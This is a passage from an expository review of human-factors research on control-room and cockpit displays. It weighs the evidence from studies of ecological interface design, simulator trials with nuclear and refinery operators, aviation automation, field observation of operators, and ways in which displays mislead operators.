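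The conclusion is probably right, but the argument is weak. Vicente found that people recalled the added values better with the balance display in shuffled trials too. The simplest explanation is that the balance display had shown them those values and the component drawing had not. If so, the better recall reflects the information displayed and is little evidence of understanding.

Hajdukiewicz and Vicente tested the form directly in a second experiment. Sixteen new participants learned to run the plant with the balance display over 60 start-ups. For the last 20, the experimenters kept the plant the same but changed the on-screen scales of the balance graphs for eight people and of the individual components, such as valves, for the other eight.

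Until then, the inflow and outflow bars had shared the same scale, so the line between them was vertical when the flows were equal. With different scales, the line could lean even when the reservoir was in balance, because a flow of 10 units fills half of a scale that ends at 20 but only a quarter of one that ends at 40. The numbers needed to work out the balance were still on the screen.

Start-ups took 33% longer on average for people whose balance graphs had changed, and 14% longer for people whose component scales had changed. The number of times the plant swung past its targets rose by 190% in the first group and by 51% in the second. Seven of the eight people with altered component scales still reported using the balance graphs, but only three of the eight with altered graphs did. The other five went back to fixed recipes or trial and error. Two people with altered graphs seemed unaffected,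 and both had worked out the balances by reasoning.

This is the best evidence from DURESS that the form of a display matters, since everyone had access to the same quantities throughout. But the altered graph was worse than no graph in one respect, because it gave a false cue that digits would not have given. For 60 start-ups a vertical line had meant "steady", and after the change it no longer reliably did. The experiment therefore shows how much people had come to rely on the shape of the graph, but not that they did better with the graph than they would have with numbers.

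A third display, a component drawing with the 18 added values printed beside their parts, would help to answer that question. If people did as well with it as with the balance display, the added information would explain the earlier results. If they did no better than with the plain drawing, the graphs would explain them. A result in between seems most likely, since people would still have to do the arithmetic.

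### Missing and faulty sensors

The DURESS computer has exact values for all flows because it generates them. A real plant has meters only where someone installed them, and a display of balances needs more measurements than a conventional one. When a meter is missing, the computer can often calculate the value from other meters, but then one faulty sensor can mislead the operator about several parts of the plant.

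Suppose a pump sends 10 litres per second into a pipe that splits in two, with one branch feeding each reservoir. One meter measures the total flow and another measures the first branch. The computer subtracts to find the flow in the second branch, so when the first carries 6 litres per second, the display shows 4 in the second. The operator then adjusts the valves so that the true flows become 3 and 7, but the meter on the first branch sticks at 6 and the display still shows 6 and 4. The first reservoir is receiving 3 litres per second less than its graph indicates, so it seems to be leaking. The second is receiving 3 more, so it seems to be gaining water from an unknown source. An operator who noticed that the two errors were the same size might suspect the meter. A third meter, on the second branch, would make the fault much easier to find, because its reading of 7 and the stuck reading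 of 6 would not add up to 10.

In Reising's *The Impact of Instrumentation Location and Reliability on the Performance of Operators* (1999), participants controlled a simulated pasteuriser, a plant that heats a liquid to kill microbes. They used either an ecological display or a conventional mimic that showed the measured values as digits. Sensor failures did not make it harder to keep the pasteuriser steady with either display.

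Diagnosis depended more on the instruments. The ecological display seemed to help when each derived quantity had dedicated sensors. When the computer had to derive the same quantities from sensors farther away, people using the display were still good at detecting problems and reasoning about them in general terms, but they diagnosed them less accurately. The example of the stuck meter roughly suggests this result, since the graphs show that something is wrong but indicate the wrong location.

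Diagnosis was best with the ecological display and a full set of instruments. With the minimum set, performance fell more on the ecological display than on the mimic and ended slightly below it, although the final difference was not statistically significant. Reising found neither display superior for diagnosis or control when results were averaged over all conditions, and suggested that designers might improve the ecological display by also analysing what operators do. Adding balance graphs to an existing plant without adding sensors may therefore bring little benefit.

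Noise, or random error in the readings, seems to do less harm. In *Ecological interface design and sensor noise*, St-Cyr, Jamieson and Vicente (2013) gradually increased the noise in selected sensors of DURESS III, the next version of the simulation. People using the ecological display reached their targets significantly faster than the others at every level of noise. Reaching targets faster does not show that they could also diagnose faults better. Noise also differs from sensor failure, because an operator can judge the average of a noisy reading by watching it for a while, whereas a stuck meter keeps showing the same wrong value.

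## Experiments with professional operators in full simulators

Most participants in the DURESS experiments were students, and the plant they controlled had only two reservoirs. Power station operators have years of practice with their displays. To find out whether the DURESS results carry over to them, researchers need a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a real control room and simulates the entire plant. Simulator time is expensive and plants can spare few licensed operators, so these experiments are usually small.

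### Six crews and three displays

In 2005 the Halden Reactor Project, an international nuclear research programme in Norway, tested ecological displays together with the universities of Toronto and Waterloo. In *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design*, Lau, Jamieson and colleagues (2008) describe this as the first such test with professional operators in a realistic nuclear control room. The Halden Project and a Canadian government research council paid for the test.

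The simulator reproduced a working 1,200-megawatt boiling water reactor, which *Ecological Interface Design for Turbine Secondary Systems in a Nuclear Power Plant* (Kwok, 2007) identifies as Forsmark 3 in Sweden. The six licensed crews came from an identical plant, and each had a reactor operator and a turbine operator. The designers made ecological displays only for the turbine side of the plant, where steam drives the turbines, condenses and returns to the reactor as water. The results therefore concern only the six turbine operators.

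Each experiment used three sets of displays. The traditional set reproduced the plant's old wall panels on a screen, as mimic diagrams with numbers beside the parts. For the advanced set, process experts added small trend graphs and some configural graphics to these mimics. The designers of the ecological set started from the plant's purposes and physical laws. Its condenser page graphs mass and energy and shows heat lost beside heat gained.

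The comparison did not cleanly separate pictures of equipment from pictures of relations, because the advanced set contained some of both and operators with the ecological set still used the traditional mimics for the rest of the plant. All three sets had the same alarms and the same way of operating the valves and pumps.

Every crew worked through six scenarios, with instructions to hold the power level and keep the plant safe. In three of them, the plant's owners had foreseen the faults, and the crew could deal with them by following a procedure. No procedure fitted the other three. Each scenario began with five to ten minutes in which something was going wrong but no alarm had sounded. The experimenters then briefly froze the simulator, and the crew spent another 30 to 40 minutes dealing with the alarms and their causes.

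### Scoring the operators

Before the experiment, process experts worked out the best way to handle each scenario and broke it into items, such as an action the operator should take, or how quickly or by what strategy to take it. During the run, an expert watched and listened to the operator and awarded 0 to 3 points for each item. The score was the plain average of these points. It has no absolute meaning, but researchers can compare it with scores from other displays.

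The scorer presumably knew which display was in use, but bias towards the ecological displays seems unlikely because the study's process expert had co-written the reports that introduced the advanced displays.

After each phase, the operators also rated its difficulty on five questions, from "very difficult" to "very easy". Lau and colleagues used these ratings to adjust the scores statistically for workload, so that the scores would better reflect problem solving. This adjustment is questionable because one of the questions asked about vague displays and missing information, so the ratings partly measured the displays themselves. Operators also seemed to find the work easier with the advanced and ecological sets than with the traditional one. Adjusting for workload may therefore have removed part of the newer displays' benefit or otherwise distorted the comparison. The ratings correlated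 only weakly with the scores (0.31), which limits the possible distortion.

### Before the first alarm

Lau and colleagues tested whether the display had an overall effect, and whether its effect depended on the scenario type or the phase. In the table, F is the ratio of the variation between conditions to the unexplained variation. An F near 1 means that the differences are about as large as chance would produce.

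| Effect tested | F | p |
|---|---|---|
| Display, across all conditions | 0.99 | 0.41 |
| Display, depending on whether a procedure fitted | 1.97 | 0.19 |
| Display, depending on whether an alarm had sounded | 8.09 | below 0.01 |
| Display, depending on both | 6.08 | 0.02 |

Averaged over all scenario types and phases, the type of display had no detectable effect on operators' scores. But operators scored higher with the ecological displays before the first alarm in scenarios that had no procedure. Differences in the other conditions were negligible. The combined effect of display, scenario type and phase accounted for 12% of the variation in scores.

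In theory, a display of physical laws should help operators most before the first alarm, when they can learn that something is wrong only from the readings. The leaking tank with its row of green lights is a similar case. Once an alarm sounds, all operators know that something is wrong, whichever display they have.

Each operator used each display in one scenario with a procedure and one without, so the advantage comes from only six scores per display. One or two unusually good or bad runs could have changed the result. With so few operators, the experiment could detect only large effects, so finding no overall difference is weak evidence that the displays are equally good.

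The theory also predicted an advantage after the alarm, but none appeared. Lau and colleagues suggested that by then operators were mostly carrying out plans they had already made, which demands less reasoning. They also noted that the ecological displays gave operators no new way to act. Both explanations are plausible, but they were proposed after the results were known, and the experiment did not test them.

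The operators had worked with conventional displays for years before they received six hours of training on the first day and a one-hour refresher on the second. This probably worsened their performance with the ecological displays, and users experienced with those displays might do better. But the crews also knew that something would go wrong within minutes, which may have improved their performance with the ecological displays, and operators on an ordinary shift get no such warning.

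### What else the Halden crews showed

Catherine Burns, who also worked on the experiment, led a separate 2008 paper on situation awareness that found much the same pattern. Awareness was better with the ecological displays when no procedure fitted, mainly before the first alarm. The advantage appeared on two different measures, so the expert's scoring is less likely to have produced it. However, the paper is not an independent replication, because the measurements came from the same people in the same sessions.

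Kwok described the results more modestly. Operators new to the ecological displays had moderate to good awareness, comparable with awareness on displays that give each sensor its own indicator. This is compatible with Burns's result if the advantage was limited to a small part of the experiment. Kwok's expectation of more benefit after proper training is reasonable but remains a prediction.

A Finnish team from the research centre VTT helped to collect the data and analysed how the operators worked. Salo and Norros (2009), in *The effect of display type on process control performance*, found that neither the display alone nor the scenario alone made a significant difference to the outcome. They thought a display can encourage good ways of working, but whether these lead to a good outcome depends on what the situation demands. The ecological displays supported fast detection and thinking in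 terms of the plant's functions. The operators saw the potential of these displays but had not fully mastered them after the short training. Salo and Norros concluded that designers should provide several kinds of display because the critical information varies with the situation.

This conclusion carries some weight because Halden and Toronto, not VTT, had designed the displays and the experiment and done the statistical analysis.

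### Overview displays in refineries

Jamieson, one of the Halden researchers, had already tested an ecological display for a petrochemical process with professional operators in a full-scope simulator. The results, published in 2007, agreed with many of the laboratory findings, according to Lau and colleagues. In a companion paper, Jamieson and others examined how to combine an analysis of physical laws with an analysis of the operator's tasks. Lau and colleagues recommended the same combination after the Halden experiments, where the ecological displays had given no added benefit for work that followed a procedure.

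Other industrial studies have concentrated on the overview display, an always-visible page that summarises the plant while other pages show the detail. *Functional Versus Schematic Overview Displays* (Tharanathan, Bullemer and colleagues, 2010) compared two such displays in a study of 18 operators from two refineries. The schematic version was a mimic diagram with numbers beside the equipment. The functional version showed the same variables on newly designed gauges, grouped by the functions of the plant.

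On the schematic display, a flow might read 45.3, then 50.0, then 52.3. An operator would have to remember that the normal range ends at 50 to know that the flow had left it. The new gauges marked the normal range and the alarm limits, so the operator could see how close a value was to its limit and how fast it was approaching it.

To keep them busy, the operators matched pictures of flags on one screen while watching recordings of plant upsets on another. They called out each change they noticed, such as a variable moving from normal to abnormal. The recordings stopped twice for questions about the state of particular variables.

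| Measure | Schematic display | Functional display |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that operators called out | 11.9% | 28.8% |
| Correct answers when the recording stopped | 56.4% | 62.8% |

The operators matched about as many flags with either display, so the improvement did not come from neglecting the other task. They also had far more experience with schematics and had first seen the new gauges that day. But they missed more than two thirds of the changes even with the better display, and its advantage in spotting changes was smaller in the busier scenarios. Tharanathan and colleagues thought that the new shapes might become visually overwhelming when many variables moved at once.

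The functional display differed from the schematic in both its gauges and its layout, so we cannot tell from the experiment which helped. The operators credited the gauges. If they were right, little of the benefit came from showing balances of mass or energy, because most of the gauges compared one variable with its own limits. Such gauges are simpler than an ecological display and need no additional sensors, but they would not reveal the leak in the tank, where every value was within its limits.

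The operators could not control anything, so the study tested what they noticed rather than how well they ran a plant. The Abnormal Situation Management Consortium paid for it. Honeywell, which makes control systems and employed several of the researchers, leads the consortium.

A later experiment compared three overview displays that members of the same consortium had designed (Vargas, 2015, *Evaluating Skill-, Rule-, and Knowledge-based Design*). At a Sasol plant in South Africa, 48 operators, 16 for each display, watched a simulated crude oil process and clicked a button whenever a variable changed state. They also had a second monitoring task on another screen.

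The Calm Water display is a flat line that rises into peaks or sinks into valleys when variables leave their normal range. Heat Map uses shades of red for high values and blue for low ones, and shows the variables' recent history. Visual Thesaurus has a differently shaped gauge for each kind of variable, such as level or temperature, and is the most pictorial of the three in the everyday sense.

| Display | Changes detected | Average time to respond | Awareness questions answered correctly |
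|---|---|---|---|
| Calm Water | 34.9% | 27.1 seconds | 33.4% |
| Heat Map | 27.9% | 29.3 seconds | 40.0% |
| Visual Thesaurus | 26.8% | 38.3 seconds | 41.8% |

Operators detected significantly more changes with Calm Water than with the other two displays, and they were slowest with Visual Thesaurus. On Calm Water, the buttons were together at the top of the screen, and a button's label turned bold when its variable changed state. Operators could have watched the labels and ignored the process, so the shapes may have had little to do with these results.

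Vargas thought this unlikely because average awareness did not differ significantly between the displays. But the averages for the first trial suggest otherwise, with the Calm Water group answering only 23% of the questions correctly, against 41% with Heat Map and 37% with Visual Thesaurus. By the second trial, the Calm Water group had reached 44%, close to the other groups. At least at first, operators seem to have learned least about the plant from the display on which they clicked the most correct buttons. A study that measures only detection may therefore favour the wrong display.

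The schematic display was always on the screen above the experimental one, because the designers of Calm Water used the two together. Because of a fault in the eye-tracking software, Vargas could not tell which screen the operators were reading. The pace was also artificial. Each nine-minute session contained between 24 and 47 changes, or roughly 160 to 310 an hour, whereas a study that Vargas cites reported about three abnormal situations an hour in a normal week and 53 an hour during an upset.

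### A balance graph for a reactor drum

The closest counterpart to the DURESS balance graph in a real plant's simulator comes from Russia. At the Leningrad nuclear power plant, water boils as it passes through the reactor, and the mixture of steam and water flows into drum separators, which are horizontal vessels about 30 metres long. The steam goes to the turbines, and pumps feed water back in. An automatic controller normally keeps the water level steady, but an operator has to do this by hand at low power or when the controller fails.

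Anokhin and Ivkin, in *Evaluation of Ecological Interface Design for Supporting Cognitive Activity*, describe a display in which two circles, partly filled with blue, represent drums. A bar above each circle shows the outgoing steam, and a bar below it shows the total of the water flows. A line joins the two bars, as in the DURESS graph. The blue area also shows the level over the past three minutes and a forecast for the next three.

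Six licensed operators took part in the four-month trial. They first saw a still picture of the display with no explanation and had to say what each of its 22 parts meant. They recognised 76% of the parts immediately. Although the operators controlled the water balance in their work, three of the six did not understand the bar that sums the water flows until they saw it move with a running plant. They then learned it quickly.

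Each operator then corrected four disturbances by hand and dealt with three faults as part of a full control-room team. They did each task once with the usual panels and once with the new display. Across the 42 pairs of runs, the operators finished sooner with the new display in about 80% and made their first response sooner in 92%. The plant's protection system intervened eight times when they used the usual panels, and four of those interventions shut the reactor down completely. It intervened twice when they used the new display, without a complete shutdown.

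These are large differences in outcomes that matter, but they overstate the graph's contribution. The operators always used the old panels first, so they had already practised the same disturbances when they used the new display. The new display also put the readings in one place, whereas with the old panels operators walked back and forth between the control desk and the meters on the rear wall. A plain list of the same numbers beside the controls would also have saved them the walking. There were only ten protection events, and if the display made no difference, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would still occur in about 11% of such experiments. Anokhin and Ivkin developed the display they tested, and they name no funder.

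The trial also exposed a limit of the balance graph. If the level falls and the operator adds feedwater, the level at first drops further, because the new water is colder than the mixture in the drum, so steam bubbles collapse and the mixture shrinks. The operator may then add still more. After one trip through the reactor the water has heated up, and the level rises rapidly towards its upper limit. The line between the bars correctly shows how much water is needed for balance, but an operator who moves to that amount in one step can cause this swing. The forecast curve shows the swing in advance, though a hurried operator may ignore it.

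Most of the errors occurred in the two scenarios in which the automatic controller failed, and the new display's advantage was also smaller in those scenarios. The display did not directly show that the controller's commands were wrong, so operators waited until the imbalance was obvious. Anokhin and Ivkin proposed adding a logical check on the controller and a pointer that would show the operator an intermediate target. They took the idea of the pointer from aviation.

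### Pictures and words in the cockpit

Airliner pilots also supervise systems they cannot see, such as pumps and fuel tanks. In the 1980s NASA paid the manufacturer Douglas Aircraft to find out whether a screen should show the state of these systems in pictures or in words. Summers (1988), in *System Status Display Evaluation*, tested 12 of the company's pilots, who averaged 6,800 hours in commercial jets.

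The pictorial version was a schematic of the fuel or hydraulic system. Its pipes were green when they worked normally, empty when they were off, and red, amber or light blue when something was wrong. The text version gave the names and conditions of the same parts, with similar colours and a similar arrangement. This made the comparison fairer than the one in Stollings's slides of bombs, where only a drawing had colour.

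Each pilot flew the approach to an airport in a simulator, in turbulence, without help from a co-pilot. Three faults occurred on each flight, and the pilot had to reset the affected system while continuing to fly. The pilots took 1.3 times as long to complete the corrective steps with the text as with the picture. They made about the same number of procedural errors with both. They held their heading slightly better with the text, although Summers suspected that the measurements were too short to be reliable. All 12 pilots preferred the pictures.

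The pilots got their instructions either from a paper checklist or from the screen. For on-screen instructions, the pictorial display put an arrow beside the part that needed attention, while the text display listed the name of the part and the action. Pilots took 87% as long with the pictures as with the text when they used the paper checklist, and 57% as long when the instructions were on the screen. Much of the pictures' benefit therefore seems to have come from the arrow, which showed the pilot which switch to operate.

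Summers noticed that pilots with on-screen instructions tended to follow them without diagnosing the fault, and treated the task as a game of clearing the instructions from the screen. They worked faster and made fewer errors than with the paper checklist, but they did not always know what had gone wrong. This would matter if the instructions were mistaken, or if the automatic system failed and pilots had to work out what to do themselves. The experiment measured speed and errors well, but did not test whether the pilots understood the state of their aircraft.

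### The image of flight

Soviet psychologists studied this loss of understanding directly. Their work is available in English mainly through Nosulenko, Barabanshikov and colleagues' *Man–technology interaction*, which summarises experiments by Zavalova, Lomov and Ponomarenko from the 1970s and 1980s. The summary omits the number of pilots and gives few details of method, so its figures are best read as rough indications of size.

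These psychologists held that a pilot flies by a mental "image of flight" with three parts. The first is a sense of where the aircraft is in relation to the ground. The second is the feel of the aircraft, which comes from acceleration, vibration and the resistance of the controls. The third is an image of the instruments, especially the gaps between where the pointers are and where they should be. The instrument image is enough to guide a quick correction, but a pilot who relies on it alone can centre every pointer without thinking about the aircraft's height, which is dangerous close to the ground.

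They compared three ways of flying. In manual flight, the pilot reads the separate instruments, works out what to do and does it. In director mode, a computer works out what to do and pointers show which way to move the controls, so the pilot only has to keep the pointers centred. In automatic flight, the machine also moves the controls and the pilot only watches.

Director mode made flying more accurate but took most of the pilots' attention. Even after the aircraft came out of the clouds at 100 metres, when the pilots could have looked at the ground, they spent 65% of the time looking at the director instruments. The pointers showed them what to do but not where the aircraft was, and many pilots stopped keeping track of its position. A similar pointer for the drum separator would help the operator avoid a swing in the water level, but might also leave him or her with less reason to watch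 the balance that the rest of the display was designed to show.

Pilots were sometimes slower to notice deviations in automatic flight than in manual flight, even though they were less busy and free to look at all their instruments. Their eyes moved over the panel much as in manual flight. But during automatic landings, they remained unaware for 30 to 80 seconds that the aircraft had strayed from its prescribed position. In simulators, they took about ten times as long to notice some deviations as they did in manual flight. On long automatic flights, they went up to 160 seconds without noticing substantial deviations.

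The panel showed the necessary information throughout, but the pilots had less reason to use it because they no longer needed to know the aircraft's position in order to act. Theories based only on the form of a display cannot easily explain this. The result also shows the limits of eye tracking as a measure of awareness, because similar eye movements went with very different knowledge. A better display could still help, but only if the operator has some reason to consult it.

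The form of the instruments did matter for the pilots' orientation. Experienced pilots see the ground as still and their aircraft as moving. On a common type of attitude indicator, the instrument that shows how the aircraft is tilted, the horizon line tilts while the aircraft symbol stays level. This matches the view from the cockpit window but conflicts with how pilots understand the scene. Zavalova and colleagues found that it disturbed the pilots' sense of where they were and took extra mental effort to interpret.

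In 2012, Kovalenko and Yakimovich reported in *On the appropriatenes of developing two types of «image flight»* that Russian aviation psychologists still disagreed about whether pilots need a visual image of the flight. Some specialists thought pilots must have one, while others considered a numerical image from the instruments sufficient.

Zavalova and colleagues thought that pilots on automated aircraft needed special training to keep the full image, because they would no longer acquire it simply by flying. Pilots who were warned that a faulty director could mislead them did not believe they would make such "stupid" mistakes, since all the other instruments were in front of them. They began to compare the director with those instruments only after they had made the mistake themselves.

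## Observation of operators in working control rooms

Crews in simulator experiments usually know that a fault is coming, and they use whatever display the experimenters give them. In a working control room, weeks may pass without a serious fault, and operators have years to adapt their displays and find other ways of following the process. Researchers who sat with operators on ordinary shifts saw them do both.

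### Ordinary shifts at nuclear plants

In the 1990s, Randall Mumaw, Emilie Roth, Kim Vicente and Catherine Burns studied how operators monitor a nuclear plant that is running normally. *Operator monitoring during normal operations* (1997) reports the first stage, in which they observed and interviewed 27 operators at two plants for more than 200 hours. Roth writes in *Finishing the Interface Design* that both plants were Canadian. One control room consisted almost entirely of dials, switches and other hard-wired instruments, and the other had slightly more computer technology.

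*There is more to monitoring a nuclear power plant* (2000) describes monitoring as closer to problem solving than to vigilance. A common assumption had been that it was mostly vigilance, like watching a radar screen for a rare blip. The paper attributes the difficulty to noise, because operators have to find and follow up the few changes that matter among many that don't. A large plant nearly always has some equipment under test or repair, so alarms light up and readings move for harmless reasons, and the operator has to know those reasons.

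Operators at both plants had found ways to cut down meaningless changes, make important readings stand out, create information that the designers had not provided, and use the panel to reduce their mental work. Roth called this "finishing the design". For example, an operator can mark the expected position of a pointer on the glass of a dial, or move an alarm limit when a value hovering around it keeps setting off the alarm. An operator filling a tank can set the alarm to the level at which filling should stop, as a reminder. If a reading looks doubtful, the operator can telephone a field operator, who works among the equipment, and ask for the reading on the tank's own gauge.

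These changes make displays harder to compare. Participants in most experiments use a display as the designer left it, whereas a real panel includes years of its operators' corrections. An old panel may therefore work better in its own plant than a copy does in a simulator, and a new display may improve once operators have had time to alter it. Alterations are also risky, since an alarm whose limit an operator has moved no longer goes off at the point the designer intended, and the next shift may not know about the change.

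The researchers then observed 11 operators for about 88 hours in a newer, computer-based control room (Vicente, Roth and Mumaw, 2001, *How do operators monitor a complex, dynamic work domain?*). These operators used many of the same strategies as those at the older plants but usually carried them out through different actions. *More About Operator Monitoring under Normal Operations*, an earlier paper on the same plant, explains one reason for the difference. A hard-wired instrument shows one value in one way, so operators have to add options. A computer can show the same value in so many ways that operators have to narrow the options down, which takes knowledge of the display system as well as of the plant.

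Suppose the operator plots the level of the leaking tank described earlier on a graph 10 centimetres tall. If the scale runs from 0 to 5 metres, a fall of 3 centimetres moves the line by 0.6 millimetres, which nobody would notice. If the scale runs from 2.0 to 2.2 metres, the same fall moves the line by 15 millimetres. The computer can draw either graph, but the operator has to think to ask for the second one.

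The comparison between the old and new rooms is informal. The third plant also had more automation and different operators, so the screens may not account for all the differences. The observers also studied normal operation, and strategies that work on a quiet shift may not help much in an emergency.

### Pulp mill workers at the screen

Unlike the nuclear operators, who had always worked at a distance from the process, the people Shoshana Zuboff studied had only just moved away from it. Her research covered three paper mills as well as offices. *In the Age of the Smart Machine*, her 1988 book, describes the control room of the Piney Wood mill, where workers sat before screens of numbers, letters and graphics in red, green and blue. According to *Computer transformations in the world of workers*, a review in The Christian Science Monitor from the same year, pulp operators had previously checked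 the pulp first-hand. The new work was cleaner and safer, but some operators now depended on a machine they did not trust, while others came to rely on it completely.

Burton-Jones, in *What Have we Learned from the Smart Machine?*, collects passages in which Zuboff describes workers who felt at first that they could no longer see or touch their work. Zuboff reports their "blunt mistrust of the electronic data". One worker said that the computer made the job easier but also more complicated, and asked, "What does that number actually mean?"

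The workers seem to have been unsure both what a number stood for and whether it was true. A better picture could help them understand what a number stood for, for instance by showing it beside a drawing of the vat it came from. It would not help them judge whether the number was true, because the drawing relies on the same sensors. Before the change, workers could settle that doubt by going to look at the pulp.

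Zuboff argued that the new work required "intellective skill", a combination of abstract thinking, explicit inference and step-by-step reasoning about data. Workers often had to pool their ideas to interpret the screens, so they had to put into words what they had previously known by feel. She attributed disappointing performance less to operators' wrong actions than to their omissions, such as not noticing or exploring the data in front of them. Similarly, the Soviet pilots who stopped following their position in automatic flight made little use of the information available to them.

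This evidence is mainly what people said and did during an upheaval at work. Zuboff recorded mistrust but did not measure how often the readings were wrong, so it is hard to tell how much of the mistrust was justified. The screens also let managers see more of what workers did, and some workers felt exposed, which may explain part of their hostility. Burton-Jones found that later researchers had used Zuboff's theory only in a limited and piecemeal way.

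### A large plant through a few screens

The psychologist David Woods called the narrow view of a large plant through a few screens the "keyhole effect". The DURESS experiments hardly address it, because the whole simulated plant fitted on one display. In *The Effects of Interface Management Tasks on Crew Performance and Safety*, a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, O'Hara, Brown and colleagues (2002) studied the work of finding, arranging and moving between displays, which they called interface management. They visited two nuclear plants outside the United States and an American chemical works with three plants, where they interviewed staff and asked operators to demonstrate tasks such as tracing the cause of an alarm, partly in training simulators.

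They expected this work to cause trouble in two ways. It could take attention away from the plant, or busy operators could stop doing it and miss information they needed. They found signs of both.

The clearest case of the first came from the second nuclear plant, which had thousands of display pages and only a few screens. During one simulation, an operator was lost among the pages for about 20 minutes. A supervisor came to help, and they tried to work out why the values on the screen were as they were. Neither realised they were looking at the wrong page. The values may all have been correct, but they were not the ones the two needed. O'Hara and colleagues heard about this from one of the system's designers and did not see it themselves.

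At the first nuclear plant, an alarm screen held 20 messages, and each further message overwrote the oldest. To see overwritten messages, an operator had to move the list to another screen and page back through it, or print it. Operators were reluctant to do this until they had stabilised the plant, so they could miss some alarms when they most needed to know what was happening. They also had trouble finding computer pages they rarely used. Sometimes they looked up a component's number on a paper drawing of the pipes and used it to find the right page.

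Operators at the chemical plants avoided much of the searching by putting a few familiar pages on the screens at the start of a shift and mostly leaving them there. This gave each page a fixed place, like the dials on an old panel. Some operators then waited for alarms before doing anything, although their managers discouraged this. At one plant, an operator received a series of alarms, apparently thought they were false, and did not look up the causes. The alarms were early signs of a serious failure spreading through the plant, which an operator on the next shift discovered.

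That plant had four screens at each console, two of which usually showed trends. Operators watched alarms on summary pages that gave the status of groups of variables rather than each one. O'Hara and colleagues thought that more screens might have helped the operator detect the failure sooner. At another plant, which had eight screens per console and was planning ten, a senior operator wanted 14. Operators may well be right that more screens would help, but people also ask for displays that do not improve their performance, as the research on colour found.

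More freedom to arrange displays did not always help either. At the plant with eight screens, operators could design and save their own trend graphs, but colleagues sometimes changed or deleted them. An operator could then open a familiar graph without knowing that its scale or variables had changed. A moved alarm limit poses the same risk, but a saved graph may show no sign of the change.

At two of the chemical plants, operators found detailed pages almost entirely by pointing at equipment on a mimic diagram, even though they could also type a page number. The small-plant experiments could not reveal this use of mimics. The operators knew the drawings well because field operators had to draw them from memory before moving up to the control room. A picture of equipment may therefore be a good way to find pages even if it shows a mass balance poorly.

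O'Hara and colleagues cite a 1995 survey by Heslinga and Herbert of power plants in eight European countries. Operators reportedly had trouble finding information on pages organised by plant system, especially in unusual situations. Heslinga and Herbert recommended adding pages that each gather everything needed for one task, but such pages would offer little help in an unanticipated event.

Computer screens have advantages too. In another study for the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, researchers interviewed operators and observed crews in training simulations after a conventional control room was fitted with computerised procedures, an advanced alarm system and graphic plant displays. The new systems supported the crews' performance and reduced their workload. These gains may have depended on the old room's remaining instruments, which would have kept much of the plant in view.

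The site visits are old, and screens have since become larger and cheaper, but operators still search for information. *Eye-Tracking Evidence for TACOM-Based Assessment of Procedural Task Complexity*, a more recent simulator study, notes that a complex procedure in a digital control room can force operators to search several displays and combine scattered clues before they act.

### The plant in the operator's mind

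An operator who can see only part of the plant has to supply the rest from memory. Oboznov and colleagues had Russian reactor operators rate the links between 32 plant features, 496 pairs in all, on a seven-point scale. Half of the features were people's jobs and duties, and the other half were equipment and measurements. Two pieces of equipment were strongly linked if a change in one always or almost always changed the other, and two jobs were strongly linked if the people in them always or almost always worked together.

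| Links between | Weak | Average | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment and measurements | 48% | 24% | 28% |
| Operators' duties and the equipment | 32% | 26.5% | 41.5% |
| Crew members' jobs and duties | 22.5% | 19.5% | 58% |

The operators found their colleagues more predictable than the machinery. Their experience ranged from six months to 34 years, but they arranged the 32 features in much the same way. One dimension of the arrangement followed the process from the reactor to the turbine, and the other ran from the staff who carry out orders to those who supervise them. A mimic diagram shows the first dimension but usually none of the second, although an operator who sees an odd reading needs to know who can explain it.

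The correlation between strong reactor-turbine links and high ratings from experts is less certain than it looks, because operators with more of these links also reported about twice as many strong links of every other kind, including links between colleagues. Some may have preferred high numbers, perhaps out of confidence, and confident operators may also impress the supervisors and instructors who rate them.

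### Cues away from the display

Observers can overlook some of the cues that operators use. Woods and Hollnagel describe a team that watched crews handle faults in a training simulator in the year after the Three Mile Island accident. In several cases, one operator walked over to the reactor controls at the right time, and the observers could not tell what had prompted him. When they asked, the operators gave only vague answers. Such a cue need not be on a display. For instance, an operator can hear from the clicking of a mechanical counter that the control rods are moving.

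Operators also get information from colleagues and written records. An operator may know from the shift log that a pump has been noisy since Tuesday, or from a colleague that a meter is awaiting repair. Field operators still walk round nuclear plants every day looking for deviations, and *Recommendations for Developing Nuclear Power Plant Field Operators’ Visual Inspection Rounds* (2025) proposes ways to support them. During upsets, the chemical plant operators wanted another person at the console because one could not manage all the displays. An experiment with one participant and one screen leaves out these sources of help, so it may exaggerate the harm a poor display does in a plant where colleagues and logs can make up for it. It may also miss the harm a new display does by removing a useful sound.

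New technology may also change what crew members know about each other. According to *Defining mutual awareness*, which surveyed reactor operators, American plants have begun to install digital equipment because their analogue systems are ageing and lack replacement parts. Colleagues can see which panel an operator is standing at more easily than which page is open on the operator's screen.

Operators also use their displays differently as they get busier. O'Hara and colleagues describe field studies of air traffic controllers that Sperandio published in 1978. With one to three aircraft, a controller worked out the best path for each, based on its course, speed, height and type. With four to six, the controller encouraged pilots to fly at uniform speeds on standard paths. With more than six, the controller held aircraft in stacks and fed them one by one into a stream. The controller's picture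 of the traffic became simpler as the work grew, rather like an operative image. Sperandio warned that information that helps in quiet periods can become a distraction in busy ones. A control room that seems well designed on a quiet shift may therefore fail on a busy one, when observers are seldom present.

*Investigating Cognitive Load in Energy Network Control Rooms* measured the mental load on operators of an electricity network while they ran it. The researchers chose live operations because a laboratory would have simplified the work, but they could not control which situations the operators faced. This lack of control also makes it hard to judge any display by watching people use it. When operators mark a dial, observers have good evidence that the dial lacked something, but they cannot tell what the same operators would have noticed on a different display. Observers also often do not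 know the true process state, so they may not realise that an operator has missed something. In the chemical plant's spreading failure, the operator might have ignored the alarms on eight screens as readily as on four. To find out, researchers would have to put crews through the same failure in a simulator with each number of screens.

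## Accidents in which displays misled operators

After a serious accident, investigators can often use recorded data, wreckage and testimony to reconstruct the true process state minute by minute and compare it with what the panel showed, which observers on a quiet shift cannot do. Official inquiries did this for the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, an oil refinery at Texas City in 2005, and Air Inter Flight 148, an airliner that crashed near Strasbourg in 1992. In each case the operators had displays but were still wrong about the state of the process, though the displays were inadequate in different ways.

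### Four kinds of failure

The cooling-water tank used as an example earlier could mislead its operator in four ways:

| Failure | What might happen at the tank | What would correct it |
|---|---|---|
| The quantity is not measured | The level gauge covers only the bottom metre | Another sensor |
| The signal is false | The outflow meter sticks | A repair, or an independent sensor |
| The code is ambiguous | "12" could mean litres per second or the percentage by which a valve is open | A clearer code |
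| The data are present but not related | Inflow, outflow and level appear on separate pages | A display that combines them |

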